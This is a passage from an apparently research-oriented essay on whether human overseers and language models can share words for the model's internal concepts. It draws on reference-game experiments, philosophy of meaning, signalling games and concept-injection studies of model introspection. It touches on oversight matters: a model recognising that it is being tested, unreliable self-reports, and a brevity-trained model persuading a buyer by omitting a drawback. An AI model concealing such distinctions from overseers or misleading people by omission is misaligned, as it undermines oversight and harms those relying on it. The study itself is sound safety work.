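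In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and found that neither model pairs nor mixed pairs formed shared names. Their task was closer to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's original. A director described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and a matcher picked them out from a set of 16 and arranged them in the same order. Each pair did this four times without changing roles, and both partners could type as much as they liked.

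The 32 human pairs improved from 80 percent to over 90 percent and used fewer words each round. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, with the matcher supplying part of the wording. The 18 model pairs started at 92 percent and fell to 77 percent. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and didn't cut down later.

Results in the mixed pairs depended on who directed. When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy started at about 85 percent and then fell by roughly 15 percentage points per round. When the person directed, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and never improved, and the partners used far more words than the other pairs did.

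The transcripts suggest several causes. As director, GPT-5.2 often added new details to a description that had already worked. With human matchers, its wording also overlapped less and less with its wording in the previous round. As matcher, it usually confirmed a choice by repeating the entire description, whereas a person would type "ok". Some people asked GPT-5.2 questions at first and then seemed to give up. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers accuracy no matter how good the names are.

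That last failure may help explain why Zeng and colleagues' model pairs declined while Jones and colleagues' approached a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before answering, to make it reply quickly. Jones and colleagues used a low reasoning setting. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on in a small follow-up, model pairs scored 92 to 100 percent in the last round.

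Zeng and colleagues don't count this as evidence of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92 percent can improve by only one basket, and each setting had at most two runs. A more natural reading is that reasoning prevented much of the decline, which was partly a failure to keep track of the task. The descriptions stayed long even with reasoning, so the model pairs still didn't develop short names.

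The tasks also differed in other ways. In Jones and colleagues' study, partners swapped roles and saw the right answer after every description, which gave GPT-5 a reliable record to use. Any of these differences could matter, and neither team varied them one at a time.

In another follow-up, Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with other models. Pairs with Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50 percent, and pairs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8 or 62 percent, depending on which model directed. These results fit the idea that copies of one model do well together because they describe and interpret things alike, but again there were at most two runs of each pairing.

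Older models did much worse in Zhao and Conwell (2025), *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, which had pairs of copies of the same model play six rounds. According to Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model pairs stayed between 10 and 30 percent correct, while human pairs in existing data rose from 78 to 96 percent. The models' first descriptions mostly looked accurate, which suggests that they struggled mainly to match descriptions to figures.

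Results have changed quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### Agreement or shared habits?

Two speakers who describe the same figure will use some of the same words even if they have never met, so high word overlap between partners is weak evidence that they agreed on anything. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a control that removes the partners' shared history.

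Suppose one pair calls a certain shape "the batman" and another pair calls it "the crown". The researchers take a round from each pair in which that shape was the target, choosing rounds from about the same point in the two sessions and, as far as possible, with the same outcome and a similar number of turns. They then measure the overlap in wording as if a speaker from the first pair had been talking to a speaker from the second. Both speakers know the task and have described the shape before, but never to each other. If partners' shared wording comes from what they worked out together, most of it should be missing from these artificial pairs.

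Wang and colleagues applied this to 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games and to 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies, with reasoning set to high, that played a typed version. People succeeded in the end in 99.8 percent of rounds, and GPT-5 in 95 percent. Over a session, people cut the number of content words in their descriptions to about 30 percent of where it started, while GPT-5 cut it only to about 90 percent.

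The researchers then counted the turns that contained at least one expression both partners used. About one turn in five did in real human pairs, but hardly any did in artificial human pairs, so the overlap between human partners came mostly from their history together. For GPT-5, the figure was 98 percent in both real and artificial pairs, so copies that had never exchanged a message shared expressions as often as copies that had been playing together.

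A typical GPT-5 description was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Any copy of GPT-5 looking at the same shape is likely to write something similar, so the partners agree mainly because they share habits of description. This also suggests why those habits would be of little use to a person, who describes shapes differently.

The control is limited because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and with so many words nearly every turn will contain something shared. The measure was already at its maximum, so real pairs could not score higher. On a second measure, which tracks how much shared material a pair reuses over a session, real GPT-5 pairs scored somewhat higher than artificial ones in the middle rounds. The GPT-5 sessions were also short, because the program ended a session whenever the speaker gave away the target's label.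 A given shape came up only 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, so GPT-5 had few chances to develop a name. The study also did not pair people with GPT-5.

Copies of GPT-5 may share habits of description from the start and still misunderstand each other at first, which could explain why they were right only 56 percent of the time in the first block of Jones and colleagues' experiment. A shared habit doesn't guarantee that the matcher can tell which of ten similar figures a description fits. Once the right answer is on record, the habit becomes useful, because the director will probably write nearly the same description again and the matcher can look it up. Running the artificial-pair control on Jones and colleagues' transcripts would test this explanation.

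### Training for short names that work

Each word takes a person some effort, which gives people a reason to shorten their descriptions that models lack. Models can instead be told to be brief, and Hua and colleagues tried several prompts for this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller open models. When told to make each description shorter than the last, most models did so but kept introducing new words. They became both brief and consistent only when the prompt spelled out the whole procedure, including which words to keep and when to stop, so they were following instructions specific to that game.

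Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, built the wish for brevity into training. They had a speaker model and a listener model, both based on Gemma-3-12B, play games with sets of four pictures. In each round the speaker model produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener model made a choice for each. The training rule is

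*u*\* = the shortest description for which the listener chose correctly

and the speaker model learns to prefer *u*\* to every candidate that was longer or that led to a wrong choice.

For example, suppose the four candidates are "a person skating with both arms out in front" (correct), "ice skater with arms out" (correct), "person standing on one leg" (wrong) and "skater" (wrong). The rule picks "ice skater with arms out", the shorter of the two correct descriptions. Later in the game, the listener can also draw on earlier rounds. If "skater" is now enough, the rule picks it. The rule doesn't compare descriptions with earlier ones or require reuse, so descriptions get shorter because shorter phrases start to work as the history builds up. In the model of speakers by Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, a weight sets how much accuracy a speaker will give up for brevity. The rule here needs no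 such weight, because it uses length only to choose between descriptions that succeed.

The researchers then tested the speaker model with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and success rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, the figures were 29 percent and 27 percent. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this model than to the comparison models. The model reused its earlier words and chose names that suited the set of images. For example, when two photographs in a set showed kites, it settled on a phrase that didn't mention kites.

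Both parts of the rule were necessary. A version trained only for success was more accurate overall, but it used much longer messages and didn't improve during the game. A version trained only for brevity brought the listener's accuracy down to about the level of guessing on photographs. (For that version, the listener was GPT-5-mini.)

So people can follow names that a model introduces, at least when the model has had the right training and there are only four pictures. However, the model always described and the person always clicked, so the person could not propose a name, ask a question or object to a description. For tangrams, the researchers also had to adapt the model's image processing beforehand, using descriptions that people had written, because the original model couldn't tell the figures apart in words. This adaptation was not enough by itself, since a comparison model that had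 it but wasn't trained for success and brevity didn't develop short, stable names. But the adaptation may have given the model some of the human ways of seeing the figures that GPT-5 seems to have lacked in the mixed pairs.

Hua and colleagues built training examples from the dialogue in 2,000 television scripts, using software to find places where characters mention the same thing more than once. In a script from *Frasier*, for example, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade". Some of the training examples teach the model to prefer the short phrase for a later mention, and others teach it to prefer the full phrase for the first mention, when the listener wouldn't know what the short one referred to. The researchers also added a special token that the model produces just before it mentions something again, to mark it as familiar.

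After this training, Gemma-2-9B shortened its descriptions in the word game by 26 percent between the first and last repetitions, and Llama-3.1-8B shortened its descriptions by 14 percent. Their wording also became more consistent, and accuracy rose. People still did better, ending at about 17 characters per description, compared with 31 for Gemma. The scripts contain no reference games, so what the models learned carried over to a new setting. But the listener in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers didn't test the trained models with people. In one of their successful examples, the final description of a bowl is "the round thing", which works only among the other three items in that set.

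Training for brevity also carries a risk, as Vaduguru and colleagues point out. A model that gets its listener to the intended choice in as few words as possible may leave out information the listener needs. In their example, a model persuades someone to buy a product by not mentioning a drawback. A short name for an internal concept could likewise omit the exceptions that matter most to an overseer.

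### Inventing a vocabulary together

All of these games let the players use English. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) instead had people and Llama 3 70B develop an artificial vocabulary. The players named pictures of one, two or three identical shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colors, for 27 combinations. Each player first learned made-up words such as "watopo" for 15 of them. These words had no system, so similar pictures did not have similar names.

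The partners then played four rounds, taking turns as speaker and listener, and the listener chose from four options. They were free to change the words. People could produce the right word from the starting vocabulary only about 10 percent of the time, so they replaced most of it as they played. Some people doubled a word to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes.

The 15 human pairs rose from 52 percent correct in the first round to 80 percent in the last. The 15 mixed pairs improved more slowly and reached 66 percent, well above the 25 percent that guessing would give. Pairs of Llama copies settled on their words within the first round and got no better after that. They also tended to use one word for several things: about 62 percent of their words were unique, compared with 84 percent in human pairs.

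The vocabularies of mixed pairs resembled those of human pairs more than those of Llama pairs, with shorter words and fewer words that had more than one meaning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this to mean that Llama adapted more to the people than they did to it. Model size also mattered, as pairs of the much smaller OLMo-2 7B couldn't communicate reliably above chance in *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025), which reports the same experiment.

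After the game, each player worked alone and named all 27 combinations, including 12 that had not come up in training. The more systematic a vocabulary had become, the more consistently players extended it to the new combinations. This is a stronger test than counting successes because it tests the words outside the exchanges that produced them. But the score compares a player's new words with that player's own earlier ones, so it doesn't show whether the person and Llama would have given a new combination the same name.

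The mixed pairs probably did as well as they did because they had less to agree on. People saw pictures, while Llama received each item as a line of text listing its shape, color and number. The experiment had already set these three features for both partners, so they only had to agree on words. With tangrams, or with a model's internal concepts, partners may not pick out the same features.

### Targets that both sides can inspect

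In all of these games, both players could examine the things they were naming, or at least a list of their features. That is why the players could find out who was right, and much of the learning in the model pairs seems to depend on this feedback. An overseer and a model discussing one of the model's activations have no known correct answer to check against.

Jones, Zeng and Kouwenhoven and their colleagues also each kept a person with the same model throughout, so their results don't show whether a second person could have used the names or whether the names would have worked with another model. When people were paired with each other, changing partners showed that a name belonged to the pair.

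A correct choice also doesn't require a shared concept, or even a true description. Bingham's program matched single human descriptions to 12 tangrams by searching the web for pictures that fit the words and comparing their outlines with the figures. It uses no trained vision model, yet it did about as well as the best of six image-and-text models, which was right 39 percent of the time, about half as often as people. In some of Zeng and colleagues' games between two copies of GPT-5.2, the researchers could tell by looking at the target basket that the director had described it incorrectly, but the matcher still placed the right one.

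## What would show that a word refers to the same internal concept for both sides?

A matcher who picks the right tangram every time may still mean something different by its name than the director does. Philosophers of language have studied the general problem of how to tell what a speaker means by a word when the only evidence is when the speaker uses it. W. V. O. Quine, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson each described part of the situation an overseer faces with a model, but none of them had in mind a speaker whose internal states other people can read and change.

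### Any set of examples fits several meanings

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives a version in which a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "rabbit". She has already worked out his words for yes and no, so she tests her guess by pointing at other animals and asking "gavagai?". He says yes to other rabbits and no to an owl.

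This evidence fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the answer may not settle the matter. The phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the speaker's yes would also fit rabbit parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve the question so that it would decide between the translations, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard think one can always adjust a rival translation to fit the answers. An overseer who asks a model to define a new word has the same difficulty, because the model may also use the words in the definition in its own way.

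Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about the physical world. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even a complete physical theory of the world would not determine which translation is right.

An overseer can mostly ignore the dispute over whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part." Both apply on exactly the same occasions, so a translator who chose the wrong one would never make a wrong prediction because of it. The dangerous alternatives are meanings that agree on every example so far but differ on a later one, and further evidence can distinguish those.

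Quine also remarks in *Word and Object* (1960) that a translator who settles on "rabbit" assumes the speaker is enough like her to have a short word for rabbits but not for their parts or stages. This assumption is likely to hold between people, but less likely to hold with a neural network. For example, the image classifier's "animal" dimension was high for cages.

### A word for something only one side can inspect

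Wittgenstein, quoted in the New Statesman (2024), imagines a community in which everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person knows what a beetle is only from their own. He points out that everyone might have something different, and that some boxes might even be empty. If people can still use the word without trouble, its use doesn't depend on what is in the boxes.

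Conversation alone can't show that a word refers to the same internal concept for an overseer and a model. The two could use the word smoothly for months even if the model had no such concept, or applied the word to a different concept each week.

But Wittgenstein was arguing against words that "refer to what only the speaker can know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he did not mean a diary written in a personal code, since somebody else could in principle decipher it. Activations are more like the diary. Researchers can record every number, though they still have to work out what the numbers represent. They can also change the activations during a conversation and see whether the model's word changes. Nobody in the beetle story could run the equivalent test by swapping the beetle.

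Wittgenstein's remarks about pointing apply more directly. Most children look where an adult points, while cats react in all sorts of ways, and he thought that language depends on such shared reactions. A few examples can teach a child a word because the child continues from them much as the adult would. A model might continue differently, and the examples themselves wouldn't reveal it. (Scholars dispute nearly everything about these passages, including whether they contain an argument at all.)

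### Two speakers and a common cause

Davidson asked why a thought caused by a cow is about the cow, rather than about its other causes, such as the light that reached the eye or whatever produced the cow. His answer was triangulation, by analogy with surveying. Two creatures respond to the world and to each other's responses, and their thoughts are about the cause their responses have in common.

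The main objection in *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) is that two people's reactions have too many causes in common. If two people watching the news both cry out, the shared causes include the light from the screen, the broadcast signal, the events in the studio and the events being reported. Adding a second person does little to single out one cause.

When an overseer and a model read the same passage, the passage is the obvious common cause, so triangulation could help explain how they come to share a word for something in the text. The activation, however, normally affects the overseer only through what the model writes. A probe gives the overseer a separate reading of the activation to compare with the model's use of the word. Ludwig's objection then applies again, because the passage influences both the reading and the use of the word. The two could be correlated even if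 the word depended on some other part of the activations. Researchers can test for this by changing the activation while keeping the passage the same.

In a definition that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson insists that triangulation gives language its content, rather than letting one person grasp a meaning that was already there. But an overseer wants a name for a distinction the model drew before the conversation began, and a meaning the two create as they talk could fail to match it.

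Davidson's work also explains why a model's mistakes are hard to interpret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that we can't tell what speakers mean without knowing what they believe, or the other way around. Suppose a model doesn't apply its word for "test" to a well-disguised test. The word may mean something else to the model, or the model may not have noticed the test. Davidson's remedy was charity, or assuming that speakers are mostly right about simple matters in plain view. The overseer would therefore start with openly announced tests.

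### Perfect coordination with false words

The philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals acquire meaning purely through use. As described in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008), a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

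Suppose the sender sees whether a passage is harmful, the receiver decides whether to block it, and the two available signals are the English words "safe" and "harmful". Two ways of using these signals let the receiver make the right decision every time.

| State | Right act | Signal in arrangement A | Signal in arrangement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is harmless | Let it through | "safe" | "harmful" |
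| The passage is harmful | Block it | "harmful" | "safe" |

In arrangement B, the receiver blocks whatever the sender calls "safe". Every signal is false in ordinary English, yet both players get 1 every time, and neither could do better by changing alone. The players can coordinate on how to use the signals without the signals' ordinary meanings being true. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013) also found that a correct act in Lewis's game doesn't always come from a truthful signal. This kind of arbitrariness is part of what makes something a convention in Lewis's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, there has to be an alternative that people would follow if nearly everyone else did.

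The players don't need to understand any of this to settle on an arrangement. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a standard learning process using urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball to choose a signal or act, and after a success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. The first success raises the chance of repeating that signal in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. If early successes happen to fit arrangement B, the players will probably settle on it.

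In Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues' *David Lewis in the Lab*, small groups of people also settled quickly on what signals meant, though less reliably when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others. Skyrms shows that with three states, the sender may use one signal for two of them, and the receiver then does best to act as if the more likely one holds. If the states occur 50, 40 and 10 percent of the time and the last two share a signal, the pair succeeds 90 percent of the time. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the rarest state, which may be the one an overseer cares about most, has no signal of its own.

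Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish a signal's informational content, which depends on what the signal correlates with, from its functional content, which depends on what keeps the signal in use. In their example, a vervet monkey's snake alarm might indicate only a 20 percent chance that a snake is near. It would still mean "snake" in the functional sense, because escaping from snakes is what makes the alarm worth responding to. A probe measures something like informational content, so it can't show what function a model's word serves. Lewis's basic game also gives both players the same payoff, but an overseer can't assume they share payoffs with a model.

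### Why some concepts might translate well

Children learn words from a handful of examples, despite all these rival meanings. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take this as evidence that people consider only a tiny fraction of the possible meanings. If a child's view of a scene consisted of a million bits, there would be 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort scenes into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. Picking one would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, far more than a child could receive. For communication to work, different people must also consider roughly the same meanings.

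Wentworth and Lorell propose that words attach to variables that different minds would find independently. Their simplest example is sorting things into groups. Suppose Alice and Bob each sort flowers by their measurements, using different methods. Their groups will match under three conditions:

- Alice and Bob expect the same distribution of measurements in new flowers (predictive agreement).
- Once someone knows a flower's group, its measurements give no further information about one another (mediation).
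- Someone could still work out the group if any one measurement were missing (redundancy).

A variable that meets the second and third conditions is a natural latent. To see why the groups must match, consider two measurements, petal length and sepal length. Redundancy means Bob can tell his group from either one alone. Mediation means that once we know Alice's group, petal length doesn't help us predict sepal length any further. But if flowers in one of Alice's groups could belong to different groups of Bob's, we could use petal length to find Bob's group, and Bob's group to better predict sepal length, which would violate mediation. So Alice's group must determine Bob's, and the same argument with the roles swapped shows that Bob's group must determine Alice's.

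In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell ran the same algorithm twice, from different starting points, to sort about 150 irises into groups. The irises came from a standard dataset with four measurements per flower. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, about as much as labels for three equal groups would carry. Knowing a flower's label from one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other, so one label supplied about 86 percent of the information in the other.

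This partly answers the worry that any word could mean anything. Wentworth and Lorell say that they can't yet handle cases where two agents only roughly agree in their predictions. They also assume that both agents start from the same measurements, and they concede that group labels are far too simple for most everyday words. They suggest that the shared starting point could be agreement about what is near what in space and time. That may suit people and robots better than a model that learned mainly from text.

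The iris test is also an easy one, because the two "minds" were the same program applied to the same flowers. Redundancy may fail for the concepts that matter most in oversight. For example, a model might recognize a test from a single odd detail, with nothing else in the passage to indicate that it is a test.

Even where the conditions hold, the argument doesn't establish whether a word refers to "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Each is present exactly when the other is, so they count as the same variable in the theory. That is probably good enough for an overseer. Davidson compared such differences to the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

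### Five tests of a shared word

Nobody can check a word against every possible rival, but these arguments suggest five tests that would expose the likeliest failures:

1. The word picks out the right cases. This is the translator's basic evidence.
2. It rules out near misses, which are cases that fit a rival meaning but not the intended one.
3. It extends to new cases, since the two sides may continue differently from the same examples.
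4. Changing the internal state changes the word's use. Otherwise the word might depend only on the text.
5. A person or model outside the original exchange can use it, so it is more than a private arrangement like arrangement B.

Suppose an overseer and a model coin the word "brask" while comparing benchmark questions with ordinary requests, and the model applies it to the benchmark questions. The word might mean "this is a test of the model", "this has a known answer" or "this is in exam format". These three features can combine in eight ways.

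| Passage | Test? | Known answer? | Exam format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice physics question from a benchmark | yes | yes | yes |
| A customer's request for a refund | no | no | no |
| A researcher's request for a poem, "to test your style" | yes | no | no |
| A traveler's question about the capital of Mongolia | no | yes | no |
| A teacher's draft of numbered essay questions on just war | no | no | yes |
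| A researcher's casual "quick check: what is 17 times 24?" | yes | yes | no |
| The same essay questions, with a note that the model's answers will be graded | yes | no | yes |
| A student's numbered chemistry problems | no | yes | yes |

A word could sort eight passages into those it applies to and those it doesn't in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The original conversation covered only the first two rows, which leaves 64 ways open, including those that match all three proposed meanings.

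Checking "brask" on more cases like those would rule out a meaning such as "this is about physics", but each of the three proposed meanings would fit them all perfectly. The poem, the traveler's question and the essay questions can separate the three because each fits exactly one meaning. If the model applies "brask" to the poem and not to the other two, only "this is a test" remains of the three. The model could still sort the remaining passages in eight ways. One of these corresponds to "a test, or anything with both a known answer and exam format", and only the chemistry problems would distinguish that meaning from "this is a test".

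*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes the same point about reference games. A listener's alternatives determine which distinctions a message must carry, and a game with a single target cannot show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". Researchers therefore have to choose near misses on purpose, because an ordinary sample of a model's conversations may contain hardly any.

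New cases would test whether the word depends on something that all the examples happen to share, such as being in English. They can also reveal distinctions nobody thought to make. For example, a learner driver might ask the model for help the night before a driving test, which is a test of the driver and not of the model. An overseer who had defined "brask" as "this is a test" might find that the model applies the word here too.

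The new cases should include combinations with other words. In one of Freeborn's examples, one sender signals "dress" or "suit" and another signals "red" or "blue". A standard learner gets all four outfits right by memorizing each pair of signals as a unit. If the color signal is lost, the learner can't tell that the outfit is a dress, so it never learned what "dress" meant. Similarly, a model that uses "brask" correctly but can't handle "not brask" or "brask for somebody else" may not have learned what "brask" means.

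To check whether the word depends on the model's internal state, researchers can apply the difference-of-averages method to the same eight kinds of passage and get a candidate direction for "test". The four kinds that are tests include two with a known answer and two in exam format. The four that aren't tests include the same numbers of each, so those two features should largely cancel out. Grouping the same passages by each of those features instead gives a direction for each. The researchers then steer the model with each of the three directions in turn while it reads the refund request, and ask it whether the request is brask.

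If only the "test" direction makes the model answer yes, that is evidence that the word depends on the internal state and that "this is a test" is the best of the three meanings. If none of the directions has any effect, the word may depend on something nobody has proposed, or the method may have failed to find the right directions. A yes could also come from a general tendency to answer yes when something disturbs the activations. Adding random directions of the same size would help rule that out, and so would checking whether subtracting the "test" direction makes the model stop calling the physics question brask. Researchers could also replace "brask" with "a test" in the model's instructions and see whether the model behaves the same way.

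Finally, a second overseer could sort new passages using only the word and its agreed definition. If this person's choices match the model's, the word doesn't depend on memories of the first conversation. Another copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for this person, since copies of GPT-5 shared expressions in the tangram game even when they had never exchanged a message. A match still wouldn't show that the definition fits the activations, because someone who believes that "brask" means "exam format" can sort passages by format without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

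### How many cases are enough?

For the near misses, an overseer could show the second person two passages, only one of which the model calls brask, and ask which it is. Guessing gives 50 percent. If the person's true accuracy is 60 percent, the number of pairs needed to tell this from guessing is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of mistaking a guesser for someone who understands the word (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting real understanding at this level. On 150 pairs, a guesser averages 75 correct and gets more than 85 less than 5 percent of the time. Someone with 60 percent accuracy averages 90 and gets more than 85 nearly 80 percent of the time.

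The number of pairs needed to rule out guessing depends heavily on how good the word is. About 37 pairs would be enough for a true accuracy of 70 percent, but an accuracy of 55 percent would require more than 600. Denamganaï's near-miss comparison had an accuracy of 60.2 percent on 35 items, which is too few to rule out guessing.

The 150 pairs also have to be independent, so ten pairs reworded fifteen times would not count as 150. Each contrast needs its own set, so the three contrasts that separate "test", "known answer" and "exam format" from one another would take about 450 pairs. Even then, a person who is right 60 percent of the time picks the wrong passage in two pairs out of five.

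## Can a model report a concept that researchers have placed in its activations?

An overseer who asks a model what it means by "brask" has no known correct answer to check the reply against. In concept injection, researchers choose a concept, add a vector for it to the model's activations, and ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what it is. This is the nearest thing to pointing at something inside a model. The researchers know the right answer because they put the concept there, just as the experimenters in a tangram game know which card is the target.

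### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) tested Anthropic's Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Lindsey built a vector for each word by the difference-of-averages method, comparing the model's activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" with its average for the same prompt about other words. Lindsey then steered the model with the bread vector at one layer, trying several strengths, in a new conversation that didn't mention bread. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

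An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because adding the bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", and a model that has written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and the injections didn't make it answer yes more often.

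With these rates, a yes is far more informative than a no. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model says yes in 20 percent of those trials and in none of the others. A yes then means that a concept was injected. After a no, the chance of an injection is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 percent, so an overseer shouldn't be reassured when such a model says it notices nothing.

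In one of the odder failures, the model denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could take over the answer completely. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the concept.

### What makes a report introspective?

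Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered something about the state before reporting it, and isn't merely turning the state into words.

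Injection tests grounding directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. The bread vector could make a model say "bread" without awareness of its state, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say that it detects an injected thought. Reporting an injected thought is therefore better evidence of introspection than naming the concept. For a shared vocabulary, however, naming the concept matters more, and an overseer could be satisfied with a model that reliably turned its states into the right words, even if it was not aware of them.

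Even a successful report can contain confabulation, meaning fluent but false claims about the model's internal state. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and the experiment can't show whether that was accurate.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of its usable answers. It named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 to 50 such trials.

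The wrong names had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things rather than related words, such as "cake" or "flour" for "bread", which might have suggested partial recognition.

Correct names also came later in Qwen's answers, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects something unusual without identifying it, and that the injected vector then steers the model toward the right word as it writes.

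The concept does affect whether the model notices a change. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that detection rates in Gemma 3 27B varied widely across 500 concepts, and that the vectors themselves accounted for 44 percent of the variation. Lederman and Mahowald's claim is about what the model can tell about a change after noticing it.

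Some of the detection may also come from a willingness to agree with strange suggestions. At one layer and strength where the effect was clear, Qwen under injection said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it agreed with either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

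### Reports that the prompt could explain

In the usual experiment, only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often described these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

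Lindsey found some evidence that models can separate an injected concept from the text they read. In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the words of a sentence while Claude models read it. The models could often name the concept when asked about their "thoughts" and still copy out the sentence correctly. But the experiment didn't ask them whether a concept had come from the prompt or from an injection.

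When the goal is to name a concept, a model's mistake about where the concept came from may be tolerable. A prompt about an obsession with bread presumably also activates the model's concept of bread, so a model that responded by reporting an injected thought about bread would still identify the right concept, even though the concept came from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues also set two general conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which means that the report must draw on information in the activations that can't be inferred from the input. Earlier researchers had shown that models could learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted these labels as well or better using only the vectors for the input words, before the model had processed them. An overseer could have guessed the content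 of such a report by reading the prompt carefully.

Their other condition is that the model must represent its own states as states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large would fail this condition, however accurate it was. An overseer could still use such a rule to detect altered activations, so this condition is easier to do without than privileged access.

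### Tracing the route from state to report

Studies of the mechanism behind these reports make it less likely that they result only from a bias or from reading the prompt. Macar and colleagues found two groups of features in Gemma 3 27B that together produce the answer to the detection question. "Gate" features in later layers push the model toward "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model answers "yes."

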